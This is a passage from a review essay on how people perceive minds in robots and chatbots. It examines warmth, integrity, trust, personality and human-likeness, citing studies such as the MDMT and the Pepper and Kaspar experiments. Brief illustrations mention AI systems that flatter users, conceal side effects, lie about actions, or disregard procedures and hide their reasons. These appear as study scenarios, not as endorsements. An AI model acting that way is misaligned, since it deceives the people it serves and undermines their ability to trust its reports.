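| Human-like | .70 | .37 |
| Warm | .69 | .48 |
| Nice | .52 | .72 |
| Kind | .44 | .77 |
| Intelligent | .10 | .79 |
| Ethical | .11 | .87 |
| Rational | .14 | .89 |

"Friendly" and "warm" still go mainly with "emotional", but "kind" now goes mainly with "intelligent" and "ethical". Kindness is the closest of these words to prosociality, so readiness to help may have more to do with perceived agency than with perceived experience. This would make sense, because helping someone requires understanding what they need and deciding to provide it, which even a friendly baby mostly can't do. Warmth seems to combine a friendly manner, which people associate with feeling, and kindness, which they associate with thought and self-control. On this evidence, it is neither a third dimension nor simply experience.

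The choice of targets weakens this conclusion. They ranged from a tree to a friend, and contrasts that large can hide smaller ones, such as the difference between helpful and hostile machines. The list included no cruel person and no second chatbot with worse intentions than the first, so perceived warmth had little chance to vary separately from other perceived mental qualities.

General liking could also have made ratings on the adjectives correlate more strongly. In the 2007 survey, liking correlated with both agency and experience. Of all 21 adjective pairs, "bad" and "nice" had the highest loading on the first factor before rotation (.87), compared with .73 for "unemotional" and "emotional". Liking could therefore account for part of the .80 correlation even if people judge goodwill and feeling separately.

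## Integrity and trustworthiness

*Integrity* is perceived honesty and adherence to moral principles. It is a separate candidate for a third dimension because a chatbot can seem kind and clever without seeming honest. For example, someone who gets lavish praise for a weak short story may find the chatbot friendly, and even believe that it means well, without believing the praise.

### Three beliefs called trust

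People who say they trust a system may believe that it is capable, that it means well, or that it is honest and principled. Researchers usually call these competence, benevolence and integrity. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together needs it to know the answer (competence), to care more about their health than about prolonging the conversation (benevolence), and to admit when it is unsure (integrity). The three can conflict. For example, a chatbot might hide an alarming side effect to spare someone's feelings, which is benevolent but dishonest.

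Studies of trust often fail to separate these beliefs. *The dimensionality of trust relevant constructs in four institutional domains* lists competence, benevolence and integrity among many other "trust-related constructs", and quotes an earlier complaint that trust has become lost in a "conceptual quagmire". A single question about trust can't show which belief people have in mind. When people trusted language models' outputs less after the companion video than after the tool video, they may have doubted the models' knowledge, honesty or both.

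Trust also differs from trustworthiness. In *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, Malle describes trust as accepting a risk because one expects the other party to have certain qualities. Only the judgment about those qualities could be a perception of mind. Whether someone takes the risk, for example by handing over money in a trust game, also depends on how much they could lose.

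Competence is close to agency, and benevolence is close to warmth. Integrity is therefore the part of trustworthiness most likely to add something new.

### Honesty and friendliness in judgments of people

In Fiske's questionnaire, "sincere" is a warmth word, alongside "friendly". Leach, Ellemers and Barreto challenged this in 2007. They asked people to rate their own groups, such as their family, university or home town, and found separate factors for morality, competence and sociability. Leach (2014), in *Are we good (enough)?*, lists "sincere", "honest" and "trustworthy" as the moral traits and gives "warm" and "friendly" as examples of sociable ones. The moral traits were the most closely tied to how positively people saw their group. But the three moral words are near-synonyms, which could explain why they formed a factor.

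Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin (2014), in *Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation*, used a much wider range of traits. Participants rated how useful each trait would be for judging someone's morality and, separately, their warmth, from 1 to 9. Goodwin (2015) gives the averages for four groups of eight traits:

| Examples of traits | Usefulness for judging morality | Usefulness for judging warmth |
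|---|---|---|
| Honest, fair, loyal, courageous | 7.64 | 5.50 |
| Warm, sociable, funny, easygoing | 5.15 | 7.32 |
| Kind, helpful, forgiving, grateful | 7.30 | 7.47 |
| Intelligent, creative, logical, athletic | 3.94 | 3.84 |

Honesty, loyalty and courage mean different things, so similar wording can't explain why they belong together. Kindness and helpfulness count equally toward morality and warmth, so prosociality is a poor way to distinguish morality from warmth.

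Moral traits also affected people's impressions more than warmth did. When participants rated people they knew, traits such as honesty explained almost eight times as much of their overall impressions as traits such as sociability did, after the researchers accounted for the overlap between them. In experiments on 12 social roles, from surgeon to store cashier, moral traits had a larger effect than warmth for nine roles and the same effect for the other three. In a study of 235 *New York Times* obituaries, information about moral character explained more than two and a half times as much of readers' impressions as information about warmth did.

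Goodwin also reports factor analyses in which morality, warmth and competence formed separate factors. Americans saw judges and firefighters as more moral than sociable, and salespeople and politicians as more sociable than moral. Across 90 social groups, morality and sociability were no more closely related to each other than either was to competence.

This is good evidence that integrity differs from friendliness, but it doesn't show that integrity differs from agency and experience. The participants were judging people, so they could take for granted an ability to plan and feel that they couldn't assume in a robot.

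### Integrity as the use of a capacity

One argument against counting integrity as a dimension of mind is that agency and experience are capacities, while integrity describes how someone uses them. On this view, integrity presupposes agency, because only something that can choose what to say can be honest or dishonest. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is wrong but not lying, because it neither knows the temperature nor intends to mislead anyone.

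Zheng, Wang and Pinto (2023) found in *When Does Competence Matter?* that competence increases people's trust in someone only if that person also seems to have a good character. This fits the idea that integrity is about how someone uses their abilities.

People's reluctance to judge some machines also supports the argument. Malle reports that 20% of people decline to judge robots on moral trustworthiness. Malle also cites *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues, 2021) as finding that more people decline when a robot looks simpler. *Mortal vs. Machine* describes a trust scale for both humans and robots that leaves out benevolence, partly because current robots can't have genuine goodwill. The scale instead measures whether the human or robot has the same priorities as the person judging them.

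Research shows that blame also depends on perceived mind. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports experiments in which making an AI seem to have more of a mind led people to blame it more for moral wrongs. We would expect this result if people have to see a mind in something before they can find fault with its conduct.

Most people do answer moral questions about machines, however. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study in the US, Japan and Germany, found that people on average rated the moral responsibility of AI systems above the midpoint of the scale, although the paper describes blaming such systems as philosophically implausible. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes an argument by Ryan that AI doesn't meet the usual definitions of trust and so can't be trustworthy. Even if Ryan is right, people may perceive AI as honest or dishonest.

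The argument is also weaker than it seems. Planning depends on memory but is still part of the mind. Integrity doesn't have to be a capacity either, as long as it reflects something about the target's inner life. It does, because a lie and an honest mistake can use the same words and differ only in intention. Hartman and colleagues (2022) describe moral character as a hidden essence that people have to infer from behavior. Integrity can therefore reasonably be said to concern the mind, but only for targets that people already credit with some agency.

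### Two scales for machines

In 2019, the communication researcher Jaime Banks published a ten-item scale of perceived moral agency in machines. According to HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024), it has two factors:

- *Morality:* the machine's perceived capacity for morality, whether it works by reasoning or by intuition.
- *Dependency:* how far the machine relies on its programming or on human control, which is the reverse of autonomy and intention.

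Reviewers at the database rate the scale 85%. They fault it for starting with fewer than ten participants per item and for not reporting every item's factor loading. A more basic limitation is that the scale mainly measures moral capacity, which a dishonest chatbot could also have.

Few researchers have used such a direct measure. Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) drew on 36 studies in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* and treated other responses, such as blame, as possible signs that people see a machine as a moral agent. They conclude that people attribute an "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency to machines. The degree may depend on the machine's appearance and behavior, the person's age, and the setting, such as a military one. But blame is an ambiguous sign, because a driver may blame the brakes for a crash without thinking that they did anything immoral.

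Ullman and Malle's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust comes closer to measuring integrity. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the 20 items of its second version. The last column matches them to the three beliefs about trust:

| Broad factor | Subscale | Items | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | Reliable | Reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent | It is able |
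| Performance trust | Competent | Competent, skilled, capable, meticulous | It is able |
| Moral trust | Benevolent | Benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill | It means well |
| Moral trust | Ethical | Ethical, principled, moral, has integrity | It is principled |
| Moral trust | Transparent | Transparent, genuine, sincere, candid | It is honest |

Malle and Ullman (2023) explain in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* that the five subscales came from a sorting task. They asked 92 people to sort 41 words and phrases related to trust into two to six groups. About three quarters of the participants made at least four groups. The most common labels participants gave their groups were "moral", "competent", "honest", "dependable" and "caring".

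Sorting tasks show which words people think are similar in meaning, but not whether people who find a robot honest also find it kind. When people rate a particular robot or person, the subscales tend to correlate above .50, and principal component analysis usually yields only two factors. Malle and Ullman suggest that people may have a more detailed concept of trust than they use when they judge any one agent.

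An experiment with the first version of the measure produced those two factors. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle analyzed ratings from 759 people who had read about a robot doing a job, such as choosing airport passengers for full-body searches. They rated the robot, read that its behavior had changed, and rated it again. The robot began to disregard the airport's procedures in one version of the story and stopped giving the real reason for its choices in another.

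The changes in ratings formed two components. One, which accounted for 35.2% of the variation, contained all eight items about being reliable and capable. The other, which accounted for 29.4%, contained all eight items about being ethical and sincere. The split between ability and morality therefore appears in judgments of a robot as well as in the meanings of words.

However, varying the robot's honesty had almost no effect. Information about whether the robot followed procedures accounted for 13 to 23% of the variation in the four subscales, while information about whether it gave its reasons accounted for at most 3%. Participants may have assumed that a robot says whatever its makers want it to, or may not have noticed a small change in wording. In either case, the moral component mostly reflects rule-following, which is only part of integrity.

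Malle and Ullman report that a later experiment separated the five subscales more successfully. Information about kindness, for example, changed the benevolence ratings more than any others. But *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that the measure comes from online sorting tasks and short texts, and may not work reliably when people meet a robot.

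*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) used the measure with a real robot, a 32-centimeter humanoid that an operator controlled. After the robot broke participants' trust, moral trust fell significantly (p = .003) but performance trust did not (p = .07). Only 14 people provided usable data, and the two results are too close to show that the robot's behavior affected one kind of trust and not the other.

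The measure's scoring could also make integrity look more independent of agency than it is. People can answer "Does Not Fit" to any item, and under the official instructions for the *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019), that answer counts as missing data. This avoids meaningless ratings, but the people who choose it are probably those who see the least mind in the robot. Leaving out their answers removes some of the evidence that integrity depends on perceived agency.

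Even without this problem, the measure wouldn't support a separate dimension of integrity. Honesty and principles share a factor with goodwill, so the measure supports at most one moral factor covering both integrity and benevolence. It includes no ratings of planning or feeling, so it can't show whether that factor reduces to agency and experience.

### Mind, morality and trust in one robot

If people judge a robot by a single overall impression, their ratings of its mind, morality and trustworthiness should rise and fall together. Banks calls this possible shortcut a "moral mind heuristic" in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* (2024). "Zero-history" means the participants had never met the robot before.

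In the first study, 422 US residents each read a statement about Ray, a human-sized robot, and then watched a video of Ray introducing itself. The statement either affirmed or denied one of four things: that Ray had a mind, was a moral agent, was a moral patient, or was trustworthy. After the video, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether Ray had a mind, was capable of morality, could experience pain, and was trustworthy.

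All the ratings correlated positively, and a statement affirming any one quality tended to raise all of them. Which quality the statement mentioned made no significant difference overall (p = .058). Banks concludes that the four judgments arise together.

The results also allow a weaker conclusion, that participants were not just reporting a general impression. The correlations ranged from .17 to .51, so any two ratings shared between 3% and 26% of their variation, and people could have judged these qualities largely separately. Each rating was also highest among people who had read a statement affirming that quality and lowest among those who had read one denying it.

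The second study compared the robot with a woman who imitated its manner. Another 400 people first looked at a magazine cover, which was either about decent, ethical robots or about a celebrity, and then watched Ray or the woman. Banks had expected the four judgments to be more closely tied for the robot, but they were slightly more closely tied for the woman:

| | Robot | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations among the four ratings | .24 to .62 | .35 to .73 |
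| Average rating after the celebrity cover | 2.83 | 5.68 |
| Average rating after the robot cover | 2.99 | 5.33 |

People who gave higher ratings wanted to be closer to Ray or the woman, for example by standing nearer or sharing more personal things. The robot cover raised ratings of the robot only slightly. The difference between its effects on the robot and the woman accounted for 0.5% of the variation in ratings, which is little evidence that people used a ready-made shortcut.

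In the third study, 42 students met the robot or the woman in person. No two of the four ratings of the robot correlated significantly, and the magazine cover had no effect. Banks therefore calls the evidence mixed.

The third study was too small to show that the connection disappears in person. If half of the students met the robot, a correlation had to exceed about .43 to be significant, and the weakest correlation in the online study was .24. Most of the students were also information science majors, and some found the robot's hissing air compressor and darting eyes unsettling. The difference between the studies could come from any of these, or from meeting a robot face to face.

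Trust is the least informative of the four ratings, because someone who agreed that "Ray is trustworthy" might have meant that it would work properly, that it was harmless or that it would tell the truth. The studies therefore can't show how closely *integrity* is related to perceived mind.

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine studies, with 3,895 participants in total, that tested whether people infer an AI's morality from its intelligence. People expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral, although intelligence doesn't make anyone honest. Some of the variation in perceived integrity may therefore come from perceived agency.

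### Virtue and vice in an AI

Shank, North and colleagues (2021), in *Can Mind Perception Explain Virtuous Character Judgments of Artificial Intelligence?*, tested how much perceived mind explains judgments of character. In two experiments, 613 and 584 people read about a human or an AI that behaved well or badly. The stories concerned truth, justice, fear, wealth and honor, so honesty was one of several virtues covered.

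People rated the AI lower than the human on both virtue and vice. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference could be explained by agency and by experience. Both explained part of it, and experience explained more.

This supports the view that judgments of character depend on perceived mind, but not the view that they depend on agency alone. People may think that virtue requires acting despite unpleasant feelings. They may admire someone more for telling an awkward truth if that person feels embarrassment, and see little courage in something that feels no fear. The University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions is still some way off* similarly reports that a perceived lack of human experience may make people less willing to accept moral advice from AI.

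People usually see machines as further below humans on experience than on agency. This could explain at least part of experience's larger share, even if a one-point difference on either has the same effect. Suppose people rate an AI three points below a human on experience and one point below on agency, and that a one-point drop on either lowers perceived virtue by 0.2 points. Experience would then account for 0.6 points of the gap in virtue and agency for 0.2.

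Shank and colleagues explained why people see less character in an AI than in a human, not why they find one chatbot honest and another deceitful. A third dimension would have to capture that difference between chatbots.

### Inferring a mind from conduct

People could also reason in reverse and judge a machine's mind by its behavior. A user who catches a chatbot lying about whether it has booked a table might conclude that it knew the truth and chose to hide it, and so see more agency in it. Integrity, like a robot's face, could then affect how people perceive a machine's mind without being a dimension of that perception.

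Research on people suggests that bad conduct may instead make someone seem less competent. In *Unethical and Inept?*, Stellar and Willer (2019) ran six studies in which 1,567 participants judged the competence of people who had, for example, cheated on lab tasks. Moral information affected these judgments, even though people generally believe that morality and competence are unrelated. This fits the finding that harmful agents seem to have less agency. A lie could make a chatbot seem more calculating to one user and less intelligent to another, and averaging their ratings would hide both effects.

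The closest evidence for machines comes from an experiment on moral choices rather than lies. In *Not warm or cold, but appropriate* (2026), Zhang and Zhao varied a chatbot's conversational style and the moral choice it made. According to Dolan's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (2026), the 447 participants, from an online panel in China, spent about six minutes discussing personal stress with a chatbot that was either warm, with caring messages and emojis, or formal and efficient.

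They then read a moral dilemma, which involved life and death for some participants and less serious harm for others. The chatbot recommended either accepting a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or refusing to cause any harm. The two styles, two levels of severity and two recommendations made eight combinations, with about 56 people in each if the groups were equal. Participants used seven-point scales to rate the chatbot's moral agency, its capacity for moral emotions such as sympathy, and its competence, benevolence and integrity.

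The chatbot's style alone had little effect on perceived moral agency or moral emotion. When the stakes were low, the warm chatbot tended to seem more capable of moral emotion and more trustworthy. When lives were at stake, people saw more moral agency and emotion in the formal chatbot, particularly if it recommended the trade-off.

People also attributed slightly more moral emotion to the chatbot when it accepted harm to one person to save more people, a result Zhang had not expected. They may have seen the choice as concern for the people it would save. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* similarly found that people rated drivers, human or AI, higher in moral agency when they sacrificed a few people to save more.

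These results support the claim that people infer a mind from moral conduct. They are weaker evidence about integrity, because both of the chatbot's recommendations were principled and neither was dishonest. Dolan reports the effects on trustworthiness as a whole, so a warm chatbot's advantage at low stakes could come entirely from benevolence. To isolate integrity, researchers would have to give two chatbots the same skills and friendly manner, have only one lie, and check whether the ratings of agency and experience stay the same.

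## Personality

Someone describing a chatbot's personality might mention its warmth and its honesty along with many other traits, so personality could be a broader dimension that includes both. But the word has at least three meanings in research on robots and chatbots:

- *Having a personality at all:* does it have traits of its own, or is it like every other machine of its kind?
- *Having a particular personality:* is it outgoing, careful, anxious or sarcastic?
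- *Having a good personality:* is it pleasant?

A sarcastic chatbot that insults its users has a personality in the first two senses but not the third. A bland customer-service bot may be pleasant, but few people would say it has much personality.

Studies that use the word "personality" often measure different things. Heppner, Schiffhauer and Seelmeyer (2024), in *Conveying chatbot personality through conversational cues in social media messages*, note that most researchers borrow traits from models of human personality. Others apply the word to different variables, or mix personality with human-likeness.

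### Having a personality at all

Many people seem willing to say that a machine has a personality. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) cites a company's survey of 8,000 people with robot vacuum cleaners. More than half had named theirs, and 63% of those said it had a personality. The survey was not representative, and some of these people may only have meant that their vacuum cleaner keeps doing the same thing, such as getting stuck in the same place.

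Studies of perceived capacities can't establish whether perceived personality forms a dimension, because they have too few questions about it. The 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues had only one, and Malle left personality out as too abstract. Even if perceived personality had nothing to do with agency or experience, a single item unrelated to all the others would produce a factor with an eigenvalue of exactly 1, and the usual rule keeps only factors with eigenvalues above 1.

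Weisman and colleagues also asked only one question, about "having a personality". The last column here adds up the squared loadings, which gives the share of the variation in the answers that body, heart and mind explain together:

| Study | Body | Heart | Mind | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .23 | .67 | .30 | 59% |
| 2 | .21 | .61 | .32 | 52% |
| 3 | .23 | .62 | .36 | 57% |
| 4 | .64 | .52 | .33 | 79% |

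Like joy and love, personality moved from the heart factor to the body factor when the targets also included dogs and infants.

In the first three studies, over 40% of the variation in perceived personality remained unexplained. The figure was 2% in 2007, when the researchers averaged out individual disagreement. The unexplained variation in the newer studies could reflect a separate perception of individuality, or just noise in the answers to a single question. Researchers could find out by adding related questions, such as whether a robot has habits of its own or differs from others of the same model.

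### Friendly, neutral and authoritarian robots

Cucciniello, Sangiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *Mind Perception in HRI*, used the 2007 items to compare three styles of behavior. Participants watched two videos of the robot Pepper giving a man the same cognitive test. The friendly Pepper had yellow eyes, spoke informally and encouraged him. The authoritarian one had red eyes, kept looking at him and asked if he was done. The neutral one looked away and gave no feedback. For each of the 18 capacities, participants then chose which of the two styles reflected it better:

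| Capacity | Chose friendly over neutral | Chose authoritarian over neutral | Chose friendly over authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 85% | 84% | 70% |
| Consciousness | 82% | 77% | 79% |
| Joy | 92% | 53% | 95% |
| Hunger | 88% | 63% | 84% |
| Rage | 22% | 63% | 9% |
| Communication | 88% | 53% | 79% |
| Planning | 57% | 53% | 63% |

Participants rated the encouraging and authoritarian robots higher than the neutral one on personality, by almost the same margin. They were therefore judging whether the robot had a personality, not whether it had a nice one. After correction for multiple comparisons, the authoritarian and neutral robots differed reliably on only two of the 18 items, personality and consciousness. This suggests that people can see more personality in a robot without seeing more agency.

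But the method makes the result hard to interpret. Participants had to choose a robot even if they thought neither could feel hunger, and 88% chose the friendly robot over the neutral one. The answers about rage are also odd for a question about capacities, since an encouraging manner doesn't make a robot less *capable* of anger. Participants may have chosen the robot that looked happier or angrier in the video, which would make these answers closer to trait ratings. Each of the three comparisons also used a different group of only 43 to 60 people, and the average age was 44 in one group and under 30 in the other two.

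### Particular traits

Most research on particular traits uses the Big Five, the standard model of human personality. Its traits are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions).

Heppner and colleagues tested how little text it takes to change these impressions. They showed 168 people nine short social-media posts with replies from a "social bot", which the researchers had in fact written themselves. In one post, someone complained about a noisy graphics card. Every version of the reply explained that the noise was harmless. One version added friendly phrases ("Oh no! I'm sorry to hear that"), another first repeated the complaint as a question, and a third did both. Participants rated the bot from 1 to 7:

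| Rating | Plain reply | Friendly phrases | Repetition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 2.74 | 3.95 | 3.41 | 4.26 |
| Agreeableness | 3.95 | 4.90 | 3.67 | 3.94 |
| Openness | 2.86 | 3.97 | 3.58 | 3.51 |
| Conscientiousness | 5.97 | 5.49 | 5.62 | 5.22 |
| Neuroticism | 1.76 | 2.29 | 2.34 | 2.60 |
| Warmth | 2.29 | 3.84 | 2.63 | 3.57 |
| Human-likeness | 2.76 | 3.58 | 2.85 | 3.18 |
| Competence | 5.45 | 5.43 | 5.15 | 5.10 |

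Friendly phrases alone raised every Big Five trait except conscientiousness and made the bot seem more human-like. But they raised warmth more than any of the five, so much of the apparent change in personality may be a change in warmth. Competence and trust did not change reliably.

Agreeableness is largely a form of warmth, but the two differed in one respect. When the reply contained both friendly phrases and repetition, warmth stayed high but agreeableness fell back to the level of the plain reply. This is weak evidence that the two are distinct, because the agreeableness scale had a reliability of only .40. For a two-item scale, that implies a correlation of about .25 between the items, so the items hardly measured the same thing. The researchers had also measured six traits from an older model of human personality, but discarded them because all but one had a reliability below .50.

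Dregger and colleagues wrote a new personality questionnaire for chatbots, with about 90 statements. In one experiment, 172 people asked a chatbot for film recommendations, and in another, 135 people used one to check suspicious emails. Five factors appeared in both experiments: agreeableness, service orientation, humor, artificiality and "Machiavellianism" (being manipulative and controlling). Conscientiousness appeared only with the film chatbot, and honesty only with the email chatbot. Extraversion did not form its own factor in either experiment, although many studies of chatbot personality measure only extraversion. The participants in the email experiment also completed a short Big Five questionnaire, but it produced no interpretable factors.

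The five recurring factors are promising, but both samples had fewer than two people per statement, so chance could have determined which other factors appeared. Researchers also disagree about how many traits there are. Völkel and colleagues proposed ten dimensions for conversational agents in 2020, and Kovačević and colleagues proposed eight, which they later reduced to five.

These factors also may not concern the mind. Dregger and colleagues define a machine's personality by its behavior alone because they don't assume that machines are conscious, so they left out the kind of humor that people use to cheer themselves up, which would require an inner life. This suits a tool for designers, but it removes much of what a dimension of perceived mind would have to measure. Machiavellianism is the main exception, because a chatbot that seems manipulative also seems to have hidden aims. Machiavellianism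 overlaps with a lack of integrity, but in the email experiment it was almost unrelated to the honesty factor (the correlation was about .12 in absolute value). The honesty factor covered openness about data and legal limits, and a chatbot can explain its privacy policy clearly while pushing people toward a purchase.

### A "better" personality

*Robots with Display Screens* (Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) reports in its subtitle that people perceive a robot with a more human-like face as having "more mind and a better personality". In the study, 30 people each used a healthcare robot to take their blood pressure three times. The robot's screen showed a human-like face, a silver face with blank holes for eyes, or only the words "healthcare robot". Each participant saw all three, in random order.

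After each session, participants rated six mental capacities and chose words for the robot from pairs of mostly opposite traits. The researchers grouped 13 of these pairs into three scores:

| Score (range) | No face | Silver face | Human-like face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable (0 to 6) | 1.50 | 2.17 | 2.57 |
| Amiable (0 to 4) | 1.50 | 1.93 | 2.63 |
| Trustworthy (0 to 3) | 2.70 | 2.63 | 2.57 |

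The robot with the human-like face scored higher than the faceless one on agency, experience, sociability and amiability. Trustworthiness did not differ reliably, but it was close to the maximum for all three robots, which left little room for a difference. One participant found the faceless robot "in some ways more honest because there isn't a face".

The personality ratings partly measure looks. The amiable score includes the pair "unattractive" and "good looking", and the experiment changed the robot's face. The sociable score includes "popular", which isn't a mental quality either. A more attractive face could raise these scores and the mind ratings for separate reasons, so the fact that they rose together doesn't show that personality is part of perceived mind.

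Eeriness gives some support for personality on the prediction test. People who found the human-like face eerier also saw the robot as less sociable, amiable and trustworthy (correlations of -.51 to -.54), while eeriness was not reliably related to agency or experience (-.21 for both). But with 30 people, the difference between these correlations could be due to chance, and for the silver face, eeriness was not reliably related to any of the personality scores. An unpleasant feeling about a face could also make the robot seem less amiable, rather than the reverse.

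### Personality tests for chatbots

Other researchers test the chatbots themselves. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a study, led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind, that adapted methods for testing human personality to 18 language models. The researchers found they could reliably measure the personality in the models' answers and precisely shape it.

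These results concern what a model writes about itself, which may differ from how users see it. Gregory Serapio-García, one of the researchers, warns that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable on a questionnaire and still behave aggressively in a real task. A user who sees only the task would probably call it disagreeable. Even reliable factors in models' answers are therefore no evidence about the dimensions of mind perception. These factors may not match those of human personality either. Dregger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zierahn and others in which experts approved the questions in Big Five tests adapted for language models, but the models' answers did not form the five expected factors.

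### Changing personality and measuring mind

An experiment that gave chatbots different personalities and measured perceived agency and experience would be more informative. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, but used language models to play the users. The assistant's social style barely changed how much mind the simulated users attributed to it. Characteristics of the users, such as anxiety about relationships, mattered more. However, the results depended on which model played the user, so they may not apply to people.

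According to Cucciniello and colleagues, a 2019 experiment by Mohammadi and others also found little effect: ratings of a humanoid robot's mind did not differ significantly between a sociable and a competitive personality. In the Pepper study, however, participants chose the friendly robot more often than the neutral one for both agency and experience. The forced choice may explain part of this difference, since participants had to pick one robot even if their preference was slight.

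Personality affects other responses to chatbots. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), 360 people each talked about a charity with one of eight chatbots, which differed in optimism, authority and emotionality. People found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent, but tended to donate more after talking to them. In the film experiment by Dregger and colleagues, sarcasm and teasing lowered satisfaction to 2.77, compared with 3.51 for friendly humor and 3.68 for a chatbot with no assigned personality. Neither result shows that personality improves predictions based on agency and experience, since showing that would require measuring all three.

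### Three meanings, three verdicts

Of the three candidates for a single new dimension, having a personality at all is the most plausible. It seems to concern the mind, at least when people mean individual preferences and not just quirks of behavior. The Pepper study suggests that it can change while perceived agency stays much the same. It has not passed the reduction or replication test, because it has been measured with only one question, which is not enough to identify a factor.

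Particular personality traits would add several dimensions instead of one, and many of them resemble other candidates for a third dimension. Agreeableness is close to warmth, Machiavellianism to a lack of integrity, and service orientation to competence. Humor is the least familiar of the recurring factors. Understanding a joke is a mental ability, but Dregger and colleagues deliberately measured a tendency to joke rather than skill at joking, so their humor factor may describe a conversational style more than a mind.

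Rating a robot as having a good personality is not a good measure of whether people perceive a mind in it. The trait combines warmth with attractiveness and popularity, and people can rate a robot highly on it simply because they like it.

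## Human-likeness and embodiment

*Human-likeness* is perceived resemblance to a human in looks, voice, behavior or inner life. It raises the same difficulty as a "good personality", because it is partly about appearance. These kinds of resemblance can occur separately. A mannequin has a human shape but does nothing, and a navigation app has a human voice but no face. A text chatbot has neither a human shape nor a voice, but if it writes that it missed someone, it seems to have something like a human inner life.

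*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) distinguishes *external* human-likeness, or resemblance in looks, from *internal* human-likeness, or apparent possession of a human-like mind. It separates both from anthropomorphism, the conclusion a person draws from such cues. Questionnaires tend to blur this last distinction, because someone who rates a robot as "human-like" may be describing its face or may have already concluded that it has feelings.

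*Embodiment*, or having a physical body, is different from human-likeness. A robot vacuum cleaner has a body that looks nothing like a person's, while a voice assistant can sound human without having a body. Lacking a body probably matters most for how people rate bodily capacities such as hunger, on which they gave language models almost the lowest possible ratings.

### Cue or separate judgment

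Human-likeness could be a cue that affects how much mind people perceive. A human-like face, for example, could lead people to see more agency or experience in a robot without the resemblance itself being part of the mind they perceive. Alternatively, people may judge how human-like a mind is, as well as how much it can do and feel.

If human-likeness is only a cue to agency or experience, making a robot look more human should change its ratings for one or both. Once those ratings are known, ratings of human-likeness should not help predict how people respond to the robot. If human-likeness is a separate judgment, people should reliably find some chatbots more human-like than others that they rate equally on agency and experience, and this difference should affect their responses. Human-likeness could be both, so an experiment in which a face raises perceived experience is evidence that it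 is a cue but does not rule out that it is also a separate judgment.

There is also a statistical trap. Suppose people judge human-likeness by how close a mind is to that of an adult human, who scores 100 on both agency and experience:

| Target | Agency | Experience | Distance from the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot A | 60 | 60 | 57 |
| Bot B | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Bot C | 20 | 100 | 80 |

Bot A is the most human-like of the three, but its agency and experience scores are exactly halfway between those of the other two. An ordinary regression predicts human-likeness from a weighted sum of agency and experience, so its prediction for Bot A must also be halfway between its predictions for the other two. The resulting error could look like evidence of a third dimension, even though agency and experience completely determine human-likeness in this example.

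### Eyes on realistic robots

For *The impact of eyes on attributions of agency and experience in humanoid robots* (2026), Hietanen, Linnunsalo and Küster used AI to generate realistic pictures of humanoid robots, with two versions of each robot, one with eyes and one without. According to Dolan's *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (2026), 200 adults each saw 24 of the pictures and answered four questions about every robot on a scale from 1 to 9. They rated the robots with eyes higher for both agency and experience, and the difference was larger for robots that looked like children.

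Another 100 people took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone pairs pictures with words. Of these, 51 saw words about agency, such as "autonomous" and "mindless", and the other 49 saw words about experience, such as "emotional" and "unfeeling". Participants associated eyes with more agency and more experience. Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot's mind* (2025) presents this as a sign that eyes affect mind perception before people consciously think about it. However, someone may quickly associate eyes with emotion and still be certain that no robot feels anything.

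These results support the view that human-likeness is a cue, but the comparison doesn't show whether adding eyes increases perceived mind or removing them reduces it. A realistic face without eyes looks incomplete. *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley* uses a monster from the film *Pan's Labyrinth*, whose eyes are in its palms, to illustrate how disturbing altered eyes can be.

The four questions also make it hard to tell how much of the effect belongs to each dimension. According to Electronics For You's *How eyes on robots affect human perception*, one of them asked about personality and consciousness, and the 2007 survey linked both of these almost equally to agency and experience. Other studies disagree about which dimensions a face affects. Showing Kaspar's face raised only perceived experience, while the healthcare robot scored higher on both dimensions with a human-like face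 on its screen than with no face.

People don't always see more mind in robots that look more human. Hietanen and colleagues found slightly higher ratings for robots with screens as faces than for robots with physical, humanoid faces, perhaps because people associate screens with advanced computers. *Seeing Minds in Others* reports that people attributed no more mind to humanoid robots than to mechanical ones, but attributed more once an image included human features. Among ordinary robots, then, a more human shape may make little difference to perceived mind.

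### Why some robots are unsettling

In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, until the resemblance is close but imperfect and the robots seem eerie. This dip is called the *uncanny valley*. Gray and Wegner argued in 2012 that such robots are unsettling because their appearance leads people to see experience in them, which they don't expect of a machine.

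Gray and Wegner's experiment with Kaspar fits this explanation. People who saw the robot's face felt more uneasy than those who saw its wiring. Perceived experience predicted their unease, but perceived agency did not. The face might have caused the unease and the ratings of experience separately, so they ran a second experiment without a face.

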